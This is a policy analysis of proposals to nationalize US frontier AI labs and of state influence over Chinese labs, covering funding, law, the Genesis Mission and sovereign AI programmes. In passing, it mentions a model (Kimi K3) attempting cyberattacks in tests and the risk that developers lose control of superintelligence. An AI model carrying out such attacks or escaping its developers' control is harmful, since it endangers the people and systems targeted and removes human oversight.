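Nobody can test whether superintelligence would decide a war, and the evidence from weaker models is mixed. Mythos Preview gave those with access a real advantage in cyber operations, but China's Kimi K3 partly caught up a little over three months later. A former lab employee who writes as jhallard estimated that American labs led Chinese labs by about seven months in early 2026.

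A seven-month lead would be decisive only if it grew, because armed forces rarely put a new weapon into service that quickly. Aschenbrenner thinks it would grow, because AI systems would do the research that produces better AI systems. Much of the disagreement about a national project is about whether this acceleration would be fast enough to leave a rival permanently behind.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) assumes for the sake of argument that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states want above all to survive. It concludes that these assumptions are a reason not to race to build superintelligence, because a state that expects its rival to win such an advantage has a strong motive to attack first. It argues that racing also raises the risk that developers lose control of the system, and that whoever controls it undermines democracy at home.

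"The Manhattan Trap", a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, describes a race between the US and China to build superintelligence as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither can believe a promise to stop. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint and races only because it fears that the other will. Which description fits AI depends on how good it would be to win alone. If the winner would probably lose control of its system, restraint looks better to both sides.

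That conclusion holds only if each government believes this about the risks and can check that the other has stopped. Katzke and Futerman think cooperation is achievable. An American project "dedicated to racing", as the commission wanted, would make cooperation harder, because China would have good reason to doubt any offer of restraint.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state trying to seize a monopoly on superintelligence can expect rivals to disable its project, because AI projects are vulnerable to cyberattack and other interference. The paper calls the resulting stand-off "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and presents it as a way to keep the peace if governments manage it carefully. A single national project would be an obvious target for such sabotage.

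*Against racing to AGI* (2025) raises two objections to relying on such a stand-off. Sabotage can delay AI development but probably can't stop it for good, and each attack could lead to a wider conflict. If projects became very resistant to sabotage, the only remaining threat would be a missile strike. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's proposal, because protecting his secure site better against hackers would give a frightened rival more reason to consider bombing it. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would also make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

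The history of the Manhattan Project can support either side. Aschenbrenner stresses its slow start. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full effort began in December 1941. An essay in Common Dreams, which opposes a second such project, stresses that the danger of a German bomb had largely passed by the time the American work was well under way. Applying this history to AI therefore requires judging how close the rival is as well as how quickly to begin.

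### Whether a state project would keep its secrets

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) concludes that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier lab. Aschenbrenner thinks security alone is nearly enough to justify a government project. He argues that only the state can vet researchers thoroughly, monitor them constantly and defend data centres against physical attack.

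He is probably right that a company can't hold off a determined intelligence service by itself. But the government can provide much of this protection without taking over the labs. Trump has already directed agencies, in a June 2026 memorandum, to help the labs guard their models, and Congress could make security standards compulsory.

The Manhattan Project leaked despite its fences, censors and armed guards. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed bomb designs from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, which tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Merging the AI labs would leave fewer sites to protect, but it would also put everything worth stealing in one place, and a few hundred people would know how it worked. Rivals can also learn from published research and from a model's answers, which securing the weights would not prevent.

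### Who would give the orders

Aschenbrenner compares private control of superintelligence to letting Elon Musk command the nuclear arsenal. He points out that society doesn't keep the government's nuclear power in check by letting companies own bombs, and that special arrangements for governing AI labs failed at their first test. Ackerman agrees with this part of his case.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (2026), the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons accepts some of the comparison, writing that the heads of frontier labs make decisions alone that could eventually harm millions of people. But the president also decides alone whether to launch nuclear weapons. Most Americans are uncomfortable with that, and members of Congress have proposed to limit that power. Moving AI from a chief executive to the president would therefore not by itself end one-person control.

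The nuclear comparison also fails because a launch does its damage within the hour, whereas the harm from a model comes later, when many people use it for their own purposes. A chain of command that works for a launch order would not decide which of a billion users may ask a model about software flaws. Gibbons quotes two experts who find nothing in the nuclear world that resembles releasing a powerful general tool to the public.

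Aschenbrenner knows that the Manhattan Project is a poor model of accountability, since neither Congress nor the vice president knew about it, so he suggests that the Senate confirm the key officials of an AI project. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) goes further, proposing four priorities and seven safety features for a scenario in which the government takes direct control.

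Having several labs also provides a check that a single project would remove. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the dispute reached the newspapers and the courts, and the public learned what the military was asking for. In a merged project, the same refusal would be an internal disagreement, and probably a classified one. On the other hand, a single project could slow down without losing customers to competing labs. That helps only if the project's leaders want to slow down. If Congress set up the project to race China, they might have little more freedom to wait than the labs have now.

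### The case from innovation and liberty

Adam Thierer opposes every version of state ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that markets discover what works by letting many firms try ideas, most of which fail. Officials who owned the labs would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support before anyone knew which would work. He also fears that state ownership would threaten free speech, because AI models produce and filter so much of what people read. He would deal with the risks through general regulation and broad taxes.

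In late 2026 the market lead still passes quickly from one lab to another, which gives his view some support. A merged project would follow one plan at a time, and that plan could be wrong. jhallard, the former lab employee, describes success at the frontier as partly luck, with large bets on experiments that nobody fully understands.

Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026), a libertarian reply to Senator Sanders, cites Facebook in the 2010s as a warning. Politicians treated its dominance as permanent and wanted to regulate it as a utility, but teenagers soon moved elsewhere. Similarly, if a government bought today's leading AI labs, they might no longer be the leaders within a few years.

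These arguments are weaker against someone who thinks the danger is extreme. Thierer's process of discovery works because failures are small and the firms that fail disappear. If one failure could kill millions of people, finding better products faster matters less. His objection to "soft" measures is also too broad, because he groups profit-sharing agreements with seizures, although profit-sharing leaves the competition he values largely intact.

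### Soft nationalization

Many analysts expect the government to take control of the labs gradually, without owning them. They argue that officials want control only over some matters, such as cyberattacks, weapons and foreign access. To control these, the government could place monitors inside labs, vet their customers, limit large training runs, require clearances for key staff or classify some research. It could add measures as its worries grew and take ownership only as a last resort.

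This gradual route has matched events in 2026 better than Aschenbrenner's merger has. The government limited who could use Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, excluded Anthropic from Pentagon work, and obtained promises of early access and computing power, without buying a lab. It also avoided a huge expense, because the Constitution requires compensation when the government takes property but seldom when it regulates property.

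The disadvantage of soft nationalization is that it never requires a vote. Through a series of letters, contracts and informal requests, officials can gain power similar to what a law nationalizing OpenAI would give them, without Congress having to debate who should run the company and how to limit them. Soft nationalization may also be too slow if Aschenbrenner is right that the situation will change every week, leaving no time to build up controls one at a time.

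### What the Defense Production Act allows

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. The government has since used it to expand the production of aluminium and titanium, to redirect medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic, and recently to build up supplies of strategic minerals. The president can require a company to accept a government order and fill it before its other orders, and can allocate scarce materials. The act also authorizes loans and purchases that make new production profitable. It lets the government collect information from industry, and Biden used this power to justify the reporting duty for AI developers.

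The original act also let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Ackerman's plan to use the act for confiscation would therefore need new legislation. The current act lets the government have its orders filled before those of a lab's other customers, but it doesn't let the government take ownership of the lab.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic to get Claude without its two limits on military use. He could probably have ordered the existing product. A changed one is a harder case, because Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order for something it doesn't sell, or from a buyer who won't accept its regular terms. Anthropic could have argued that a Claude without refusals did not exist, and the Pentagon could have answered that it wanted the same Claude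 with two clauses removed from the contract.

jhallard, in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, raises a technical difficulty as well. The Pentagon can't specify a retrained model as it would specify a ventilator, because nobody fully understands how a model's refusals relate to its other abilities. Hegseth chose the supply-chain-risk designation, so no court ruled on any of this.

### Seizure and its price

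In April 1952, with steelworkers about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. In June the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Hugo Black wrote that a president's power must come from the Constitution or an act of Congress, and he found that neither authorized the seizure. A president who took over an AI lab by decree today would face the same objection, even if he cited national security.

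Congress could authorize a seizure, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners "just compensation", which courts normally base on market value. Ackerman wants the owners to get nothing, and points out that France paid huge sums when it nationalized industries in the 1980s. In the United States, his plan would need a constitutional amendment or a court ruling that the seizure was not a taking under the Fifth Amendment.

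Buying both OpenAI and Anthropic would cost around $2.3 trillion at the valuations reported in the autumn (about $1.4 trillion and over $900 billion, respectively). That is more than twice the Pentagon's annual budget. It is also about 23 times the peak annual cost of either the Manhattan or Apollo project, which The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, citing Aschenbrenner, puts at 0.4% of national income, or about $100 billion at today's scale.

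The government would then still lack Google DeepMind and xAI, which belong to larger companies. It would also have to pay for the next generation of data centres. A collapse in AI shares would lower the price, and this is the situation Schneier and Sanders have in mind.

### Whether the staff would stay

A lab's value depends heavily on its employees, and the government can't requisition them. jhallard describes a hypothetical case in which the government forces Anthropic to remove refusals from a model. Employees deliver the new version, but more slowly than usual. Then a few senior researchers leave, starting with those who work on safety, and the teams reorganise around the gaps. Investors factor in political risk and offer less money. The government guarantees the company's debts and demands board seats in return, which adds paperwork and security clearances, and it ends up controlling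 a lab that has fallen behind.

Several facts make this plausible. Researchers at the top labs can change employers easily because California doesn't enforce noncompete agreements, and many are already rich enough to ignore a pay rise. A significant share hold visas or dual citizenship, so requiring clearances would shut out some of them. Physicists joined the Manhattan Project partly because they feared Hitler would get the bomb first, and AI researchers would need a similar conviction about China.

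Two events since early 2026 count against parts of jhallard's scenario. He cited Meta, which had hired star researchers at enormous cost and still lagged, as proof that money can't buy a working team, but in August Axios counted Meta among the leading labs again. In November, political risk did not drive investors away from Anthropic's share sale, though the government's pressure was much milder than in the scenario because a court had blocked the widest bans.

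jhallard also doubts that employees will keep this power. Labs are automating their own research, and a lab that depended on 15 executives would be much easier for the government to manage than one that depended on 200 irreplaceable researchers. A government that wanted control could therefore wait. By the same reasoning, employees who want limits on government use should get them into contracts and laws soon.

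### The Genesis Mission

Trump launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with an executive order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), that called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department, which runs the national laboratories that grew out of that project, was to build a platform combining supercomputers, AI models, robotic laboratories and the government's scientific data. Researchers would use it to train specialised models and build software agents that test hypotheses and run experiments.

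Darío Gil, the Department of Energy's under secretary for science, directs the Genesis Mission. He previously spent more than two decades at IBM. The mission's partners include Microsoft, Google, AMD, Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Energy Official Believes Genesis Mission Will Unlock Rapid Scientific Discovery* (2026). A wider consortium grew from about 40 organisations in July 2026 to about 70 in November. In July the department listed 33 scientific challenges, and one of the newer ones is to use AI agents to design weapons components faster.

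Much of the Genesis Mission's support comes from other agencies' budgets or as in-kind contributions. FedScoop's *NASA, DOD and others join Energy Department-led Genesis Mission* (2026) reports that the Pentagon planned to commit over $200 million in fiscal year 2026 and more than $1.3 billion the next year.

| Source of money | Amount | What it covers, or where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Department, December 2025 | $320 million | First programmes for data, models and computing |
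| Energy Department, July 2026 | $250 million | 278 research teams from 342 institutions |
| Energy Department, October 2026 | $159 million | 12 larger, second-phase projects |
| Other federal agencies | More than $5 billion | Commitments, including the Pentagon's |
| Companies | $2.5 billion | Computing power, access to models and other help |
| White House request for the department's AI and quantum office, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | Both chambers of Congress rejected it |
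| Senate committee's draft for Genesis work, fiscal 2027 | $467.8 million at most | Congress has not passed it |

The October figure comes from ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* (2026), and FedScoop reported the rest. Gil told FedScoop that money limits what the mission can do (*1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*).

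The mission relies on the national laboratories' supercomputers and companies' cloud services for computing. A month before Trump's order, the department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips, for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago.

The main result so far is the platform. FedScoop's *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* reports that the department showed it in a recorded video at a July summit, which disappointed some of the audience. Researchers log in once, choose a frontier model and start work without buying access themselves. They can also use the laboratories' data and simulation tools. Staff have prepared hundreds of datasets for AI, though Gil says much work remains.

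Scientific results will take longer. Most of the July awards went to small teams in a first phase. The National Laboratory of the Rockies, which works on 12 of these projects, says in *NLR Awarded 12 Genesis Mission Projects* (2026) that the teams will test whether AI speeds up discovery in their fields. One team will use AI agents to make catalysts for fuel cells.

### Federal land for data centres

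The Energy Department also offers land to companies that build data centres. In April 2025 it identified 16 federal sites as possible locations, according to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*. One is at Paducah, Kentucky, where the government enriched uranium until 2013.

WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant* (2026) reports that the investment firm Brookfield is to develop a $100 billion complex there. It would draw 1.8 gigawatts, enough for over a million homes, largely from new gas-fired plants on the site. About 30% of the money would pay for construction and the rest for equipment such as chips. The Department of Energy expects construction to end in 2031, and its *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) estimates 8,000 construction jobs and 600 permanent ones.

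The engineering company Amentum was negotiating a lease in July for a one-gigawatt data centre at Savannah River in South Carolina, where the government once made plutonium for weapons. The department had chosen a developer in March for a similar project at its former uranium plant in Portsmouth, Ohio.

At Paducah, private investors pay for the buildings and the government provides the land, whereas in the Manhattan Project the government paid for the factories, owned them and hired companies to run them. Brookfield was still talking to possible commercial tenants in July, so the site may end up serving ordinary customers.

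### How far Genesis is from a national AI project

The Genesis Mission has a different purpose from the projects that Aschenbrenner and the commission proposed. In FedScoop's *Energy Department to present early iteration of Genesis Mission platform this year*, Gil says people overlook that "it's AI for something — for science, for engineering". The national laboratories train specialised models, but general-purpose ones come from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which keep their models' weights, compete with one another and decide what to train next. Trump's order gives Gil no power to merge these companies, slow them down or keep their models secret.

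The Genesis Mission is also much smaller than the Manhattan Project. Agencies and companies have committed about $7.5 billion, probably spread over several years, while matching the Manhattan Project at its peak would take $100 billion a year. The Senate committee's draft for 2027 would provide less than 0.5% of that amount. Gil calls the mission a "decade-long endeavor" that cannot reach its intended scale unless Congress adopts it as its own. The stopgap budget now funding the department's work expires on 11 December.

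## China: state funds and informal control

American supporters of a national AI project often justify it by predicting that China will have one. The Chinese state invests in AI through funds at every level of government, and in 2026 it bought stakes in DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, two of the country's best-known labs. But both are private companies, and state investors own only about 5% of DeepSeek, the better documented of the two. Officials probably have more influence through other means, such as deciding which foreigners may invest in a lab.

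### Guidance funds and the money behind them

The main instrument is the government guidance fund, a pool of public money that buys shares in companies. A ministry, province or city sets up the fund with money from taxes or land sales, and state-owned companies and banks add more. Officials can veto investments. Most of the money goes into smaller funds, which choose the companies.

The announced size of a fund can be much larger than the money in it. In December 2025 the government launched the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund with 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) of central government money, and it hopes to attract 1 trillion yuan in total, according to Caixin's *China Launches $14 Billion State Fund to Back Strategic Tech Industries* (2025). China Daily's *Venture capital guidance funds projected to empower tech innovation firms* (2025) put each of the fund's three regional arms at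 over 50 billion yuan, or more than 150 billion together. But company records list contributions of 29.6, 47.1 and 45.05 billion yuan, about 122 billion together, according to GMT8 Press' *The establishment of three sub-funds of the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund* (2025).

The most important fund for frontier labs is the national AI fund, which the industry and finance ministries set up in January 2025. *China sets up 60b yuan national AI fund to accelerate tech innovation* (Ma and Tan, 2025) gave its size as 60 billion yuan, then worth $8.2 billion. Nearly all of this money came from the third phase of the state chip fund, known as the Big Fund, according to Zhang (2025). That phase has a registered capital of 344 billion yuan, according to The Star's *New AI fund in China to pour US$8 billion into early-stage projects* (2025). Adding the sizes of the chip fund and the AI fund therefore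 counts nearly all of the 60 billion yuan twice.

The table compares what the funds announced with what outsiders can trace. Most of the investment figures come from Sina's *中网投、中移动链长基金、国智投的 AI 项目投资统计* (2026), a tally of three state funds based on company records and press reports. A dash means the sources give no figure.

| Fund | Set up | Announced size (yuan) | Investments known by October 2026 |
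|---|---|---|---|
| China Internet Investment Fund | 2017 | 100 billion planned, 30.1 billion paid in | 100 companies, at least 36 of them in AI |
| China Mobile's industry fund | 2022 | 26 billion | 58 companies, about 43 of them in AI, robotics or quantum technology |
| Big Fund, third phase | 2024 | 344 billion | 60 billion to the AI fund |
| National AI fund | January 2025 | 60.06 billion | About 5.4 billion in some 16 companies |
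| National venture capital guidance fund | December 2025 | 100 billion, with a target of 1 trillion | – |
| Shanghai's third batch of sub-funds, six of 17 for AI | January 2026 | 4.71 billion | – |

The Shanghai figure comes from the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai boosts key industries with new fund investments* (2026). The city expects other investors to bring the 17 sub-funds to a total of 22.89 billion yuan.

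By this count, the national AI fund had invested about 9% of its money after 21 months. The true figure is probably higher, because the tally gives no separate sum for the fund's part in Moonshot's July financing and the fund has never published a list of its investments. In October a director at the industry ministry said the fund had backed a batch of good projects but did not name the companies or the sums, Caixin's *工信部：600亿元国家AI基金投出一批项目 人工智能企业超6600家* (2026) reports. One public investment is in Kling, a video-generation business, which TechNode's *Kuaishou’s Kling AI brings in China AI fund with RMB1.4 billion investment* (2026) reported in September had signed an agreement with the fund.

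State investors took part in fewer than ten AI deals a year before 2018 and in more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook figures in Fortune (2026). PitchBook analyst Kaidi Gao said the state knows it can't match Nvidia and the other AI giants, so it invests where it can help most readily, such as in chips and computing infrastructure.

Some state support for AI firms doesn't appear in any fund's accounts. The government urges the large companies it owns to build more computing capacity, and its current five-year plan provides for buying and leasing computing services. In China Daily, Wang Peng of the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences said that state-backed investors increasingly offer AI firms computing power and data as well as capital. Outsiders can't easily estimate the value of this help. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) cites a warning from Stanford's AI Index that figures for private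 AI investment are not directly comparable with Chinese state finance.

### What government venture funds achieved

The best evidence on whether such funds work comes from *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* (Beraja, Peng and colleagues, 2024). The paper combines two commercial databases of investment deals with Chinese company records, which name each firm's shareholders, and identifies 1,863 government funds with $912 billion of capital by mid-2023.

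About 73% of the money these funds invested went into other funds, so a list of their direct purchases would not show where most of it ended up. Beraja and colleagues followed the shareholdings through up to four layers of funds until they reached a company that sold goods or services, and they could link more than 90% of the money to such companies. To find AI firms, they searched the companies' registered business descriptions for terms such as "machine learning" and "big data". Between 2000 and 2023, the government funds invested $184 billion in 9,623 AI firms.

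Output here is the number of software products a firm had made. At the time of investment, firms chosen by private funds had produced three times as much software as firms chosen by government funds. The government-backed firms' output then grew by around 500% by the end of 2023, faster than that of the privately backed firms, though the privately backed firms produced more software in total. The government-backed firms grew faster partly because they started from a lower base. For example, a government-backed firm that went from one product to six would have grown by 500%, while a privately backed firm that went from three to twelve would have grown by only 300% and still have twice as many products.

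About 71% of the AI firms that received both government and private investment got the government money first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had chosen the company directly than when its money had come through another fund. They were also more likely to follow when the company had produced little software. Beraja and colleagues infer that private investors treat an official's choice as information, perhaps about which firms suit future policy.

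The study does not prove that the funds caused the growth. Officials may have picked firms that would have grown anyway, or firms whose connections brought them government contracts. The study also counts software products without measuring their quality. Its sample is a poor guide to frontier labs, because it ends in 2023 and the search terms include "automation", which covers many ordinary businesses. Stanford SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, a summary of the study, adds that it is unclear whether the innovation was worth the money.

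Other evidence is less favourable. *Financing Entrepreneurship and Innovation in China* (2021), a survey of the research, found that companies seemed to do worse when a wholly government-owned manager ran the fund that invested in them. The Wire China's *Are Government Stakes the Key to AI Sovereignty?* acknowledges that the earlier chip funds suffered from waste and corruption, but argues that China has since changed its approach.

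### DeepSeek's two funding rounds

Liang Wenfeng, a hedge fund billionaire, ran DeepSeek for years without outside investors. The company became famous in January 2025 with R1, an open-weight model that reportedly needed much less compute to train than its American competitors. In April 2026 it was reportedly seeking money at a valuation of $10 billion. By early May the valuation had risen to at least $45 billion, and the Financial Times reported that the Big Fund was in talks to lead the investment. Meta.mk's *Вредноста на „ДипСик“ е проценета на 45 милијарди долари*, which relays that report, notes that the Big Fund had not publicly backed any other Chinese developer of large language models.

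When DeepSeek's funding round closed in June, Liang himself was the largest investor, with about 20 billion of the roughly 50 billion yuan, as Jiang (2026) reported in *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry*. The company was now worth about 400 billion yuan ($59 billion). The national AI fund invested 1 billion yuan, so the state supplied 2% of the new money. Before the round closed, Fortune had treated the deal as done and incorrectly reported that the first cheque had come from the Chinese government.

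The second round, in October, was twice as large. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* has the details, and Eastmoney's *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光* (2026) gives the main figures. DeepSeek raised 105.5 billion yuan from nearly 30 investors, about 27% of it from state investors. The national AI fund put in another 1 billion yuan. China Mobile, China Telecom, the insurer China Life and two state-backed investment banks each put in between 2 billion and 8 billion. The biggest investors were still Tencent and the battery maker CATL, which are outside the state sector.

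Company records that became public in November support much of this account. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that they show China Mobile, China Telecom and a Citic company among the owners of the vehicle that bought the new shares. The vehicle holds 17.3% of DeepSeek, now worth about 615.5 billion yuan ($92 billion). State investors have put in roughly 29.5 billion yuan over the two rounds, a little under 5% of the company at that valuation. OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a stake of about the same size.

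DeepSeek's need for more money is a simpler explanation for the jump from 2% to 27% than a state effort to gain control. People familiar with the round told The Information that DeepSeek doubled its fundraising target partway through because Nvidia's best chips were getting more expensive and because of worries about an AI bubble. Few Chinese investors can provide billions of yuan at short notice, and several of those that can are state-owned.

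### Control without ownership

DeepSeek's first funding round unusually required investors to put their money into an entity that Liang holds, give up their voting rights and keep their shares for five years unless the company listed earlier. Only the national AI fund was exempt. Tencent invested ten times as much as the fund but got no vote. Sina puts the fund's stake at 0.28%, far too small to outvote Liang, who controlled 89.5% of the company before the round, so the exemption is mainly a sign of the state's standing with the company.

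A lab has good reason to listen to a state shareholder, because the state can also make its business easy or impossible. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* lists the state's other levers, including cybersecurity reviews, data rules, model registration, government purchasing and the allocation of computing power. It calls this "state steering" and argues that a government with so many levers has little need to seize a company.

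Chinese developers must register their models with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, which gives officials a say before a model reaches the public. The US government instead asks its labs to take part in a voluntary review. The Cyberspace Administration also co-founded the China Internet Investment Fund, which owns shares in AI model developers such as ModelBest. Critics of the US government's shareholdings worry about the same combination of owner and regulator.

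Beijing has also become stricter about foreign investment. In late April 2026 the state planning agency told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to accept American investment without government clearance, Fortune reports. Meta's $2 billion purchase of the AI start-up Manus in 2025 prompted the instruction. Washington had already barred its own investors from Chinese AI companies in January 2025. Limits on people are harder to document, but the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had discouraged leading AI researchers and executives from travelling to the United States.

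Despite the pressure, Moonshot still raised money at home. In May it raised $2 billion from a group that included state-owned China Mobile, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup chinezesc de inteligență artificială a ajuns să valoreze 20 miliarde*. In July Bianews' *多只国资基金等入股月之暗面* (2026) reported that Moonshot's new shareholders included an investment vehicle of the national social security fund. Later that month Moonshot raised another $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion. Min's *'키미 K3 흥행' 중국 문샷AI, 투자금 5조원 끌어모았다* (2026), which cites Bloomberg, says the national AI fund was reportedly one of the main investors, while Sina says the fund led the round.

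The state wants Chinese labs to use Chinese chips, and DeepSeek has gone some way towards that. It says it optimised its V4 model to run on Huawei's Ascend processors. This covers inference, the computing that produces answers, and does not show that DeepSeek can train its best models without Nvidia. Chinese AI chips are at least two generations behind, according to the Financial Times report, and China makes far fewer of them. It is also hard to tell whether DeepSeek was following official direction, because American export controls would give it a reason to adapt its models to Huawei's chips even if nobody in Beijing had asked.

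### Why the labs may publish their weights

The Chinese government keeps American investors out of its AI labs but lets the labs give their models away. These policies can be reconciled because someone who downloads Kimi K3 gets a finished model, while a foreign company that bought Moonshot would also get its researchers, its training methods and its next model.

Officials also see open models as a success. In August 2026 the industry ministry said that users had downloaded Chinese open models more than 10 billion times worldwide, according to Beijing Daily's *工业和信息化部：人工智能正在为经济增长注入强劲“智能动力”* (2026). A national open-source platform has 11 million users and hosts over 70,000 models. Downloads are a loose measure because one developer or automated system can download the same model many times. But foreign companies that build on Chinese models depend less on American ones. The Cairo Review argues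 that Washington's suspension of Fable 5 in June will help Chinese labs abroad, because no government can switch off a model a customer has already downloaded.

The ministry pairs this support with security measures. China Securities Journal's *工信部：推动人工智能基金汇聚金融“活水” 《促进中小企业发展“十五五”规划》将于近期发布* (2026) reports plans for open-source projects in manufacturing alongside risk monitoring, a database of security flaws in AI products, and research on keeping AI under human control. Moonshot's Kimi K3 attempted attacks in the July tests. The company has since deliberately limited its October model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026). It is unclear whether Chinese officials asked for the change. If Moonshot publishes a model's weights, users can train it further, so such a limit is weaker than a filter on a lab's own servers.

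### Military use

The public evidence on military use is limited. An opinion essay in the Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs have been deeply involved in China's military industry, and contrasts this with Anthropic's engineers inside the NSA. But a senior US official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek was willingly supporting China's military and intelligence operations, and pointed to military procurement records that mention the company. The accusation comes from a rival government, and even accurate procurement records could show only that the armed forces use DeepSeek's models, which they can download without the company's help or knowledge.

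A lack of contracts is weak evidence that the Chinese military doesn't use a lab's models. An army can install an open-weight model on a closed network and adapt it to its own data, and Chinese military contracts get much less outside scrutiny than the Pentagon's. It is reasonable to assume that the Chinese military uses Chinese open-weight models for something, but there is little basis for saying how much, or whether the labs help.

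A Chinese lab that objected would also have a weaker position than Anthropic had. According to the Cairo Review, official Chinese language on military AI gives the state final authority over how the armed forces use it and gives companies no veto.

### Is the state leading a race to the most powerful AI?

The strongest evidence that the Chinese state backs the development of frontier AI comes from 2026. The state now holds shares in DeepSeek, whose founder told investors that the company is interested only in making AI models more intelligent and that he is still pursuing artificial general intelligence. The national AI fund has bought into at least two of the leading labs. The industry ministry's priorities include advanced training chips and "world models", systems that learn how their surroundings behave. The planning agency considers the labs too important for unsupervised foreign investment.

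The sums are small for a race, however. The 5.4 billion yuan that Sina traced to the national AI fund is about $800 million, and Anthropic raised a hundred times as much in its November share sale. The whole fund has about $9 billion to invest over 13 years. Its known purchases also include robot makers, a cybersecurity company and a video generator, which suggests that its aim is not superintelligence.

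Officials mostly talk about using AI in industry. At a conference in early December, the ministry's science director said that over 30% of larger manufacturers now use AI and promised more applications in raw materials and equipment, according to Italpress' *Cina* (2026). He said the AI fund's role was to draw in private money. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba still compete with one another, and there is no public sign that the state has merged their research or told them to keep it secret. On this evidence, China has an industrial policy that includes frontier labs, and the labs' own ambitions drive much of the race.

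The Cairo Review expects Beijing to go further only in a crisis, such as a confrontation over Taiwan, a lab that becomes indispensable but resists guidance, or an American breakthrough while China still depends on private firms with other goals. Even then, it expects Beijing to tighten licensing and require government access before seizing any lab, a step that could drive researchers away.

Much of this would be invisible from abroad. Company records list shareholders, but not phone calls from officials, the terms on which a lab gets computing power, or a classified programme that uses a lab's published models. The records would show if the state merged DeepSeek with Moonshot, but not if it told the two labs to share research.

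## Countries that pay for a lab of their own

Most governments have no frontier lab to direct. Their ministries and companies rent American models or download Chinese ones. Some governments have started paying for models or computing power that they control themselves, an effort usually called sovereign AI. South Korea, India and France support domestic developers, while the Gulf states have put billions of dollars into American labs.

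### How the June cut-off became an argument

A country that relies on a foreign model has to worry about both the supplier and the supplier's government. The risk from the government was mostly hypothetical until June 2026, when the US Commerce Department's licence order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone.

Supporters of sovereign AI immediately used the episode to argue their case. Outlook Business' *Tokens, Talent and Sarvam AI's Big Fight to Build a Frontier LLM* describes anger and fear among Indian technology companies. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, said "Globalisation is dead". The founders of Sarvam, a Bengaluru lab that many people had mocked for training its own models, felt vindicated, and within days they had raised $234 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion.

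In August Ryu Je-myung, South Korea's second vice science minister, said that export controls were becoming a reality and that this made a strong domestic model more urgent for national security, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*. ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round* quotes a similar point that the finance chief of the French lab Mistral made to Reuters in September, that there was "politics involved in the access" to AI.

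All of these people stood to gain from the argument, and their projects began before the order. Sarvam dates from 2023, South Korea's contest from June 2025 and France's defence agreement from December 2025. The cut-off lasted 18 days, so it probably did little economic damage abroad. But foreign customers learned that they could lose a model in one evening, with no warning and no way to appeal.

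### South Korea's contest

South Korea's science ministry invited companies to compete for government-owned chips and other support. It planned to drop the weakest teams in rounds until two remained. The goal was a domestic model with about 95% of the performance of the world's best, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea splits AI push into two tracks*. Teams are scored out of 100, with 40 points for standard tests, 35 for expert reviews and 25 for users' opinions.

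In return, the state requires models that Korean companies have trained from scratch, and it enforces this strictly. In the first round, in January 2026, the ministry dropped Naver Cloud, an early favourite, for fine-tuning foreign models, as The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reports. The ministry owns no part of the teams, but it reserved the right to change or suspend its support if money ran short.

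The ministry eliminated the start-up Motif Technologies in the second round, which ended in August, even though Motif had outscored the other teams on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a private testing firm's combined score for general ability. Motif scored 47, the highest score for any model from outside the United States and China. Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG AI Research 31, according to Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*. Ryu said Motif's technology was outstanding but that the other teams' models were easier to use and apply, according to The Korea Times' *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (2026).

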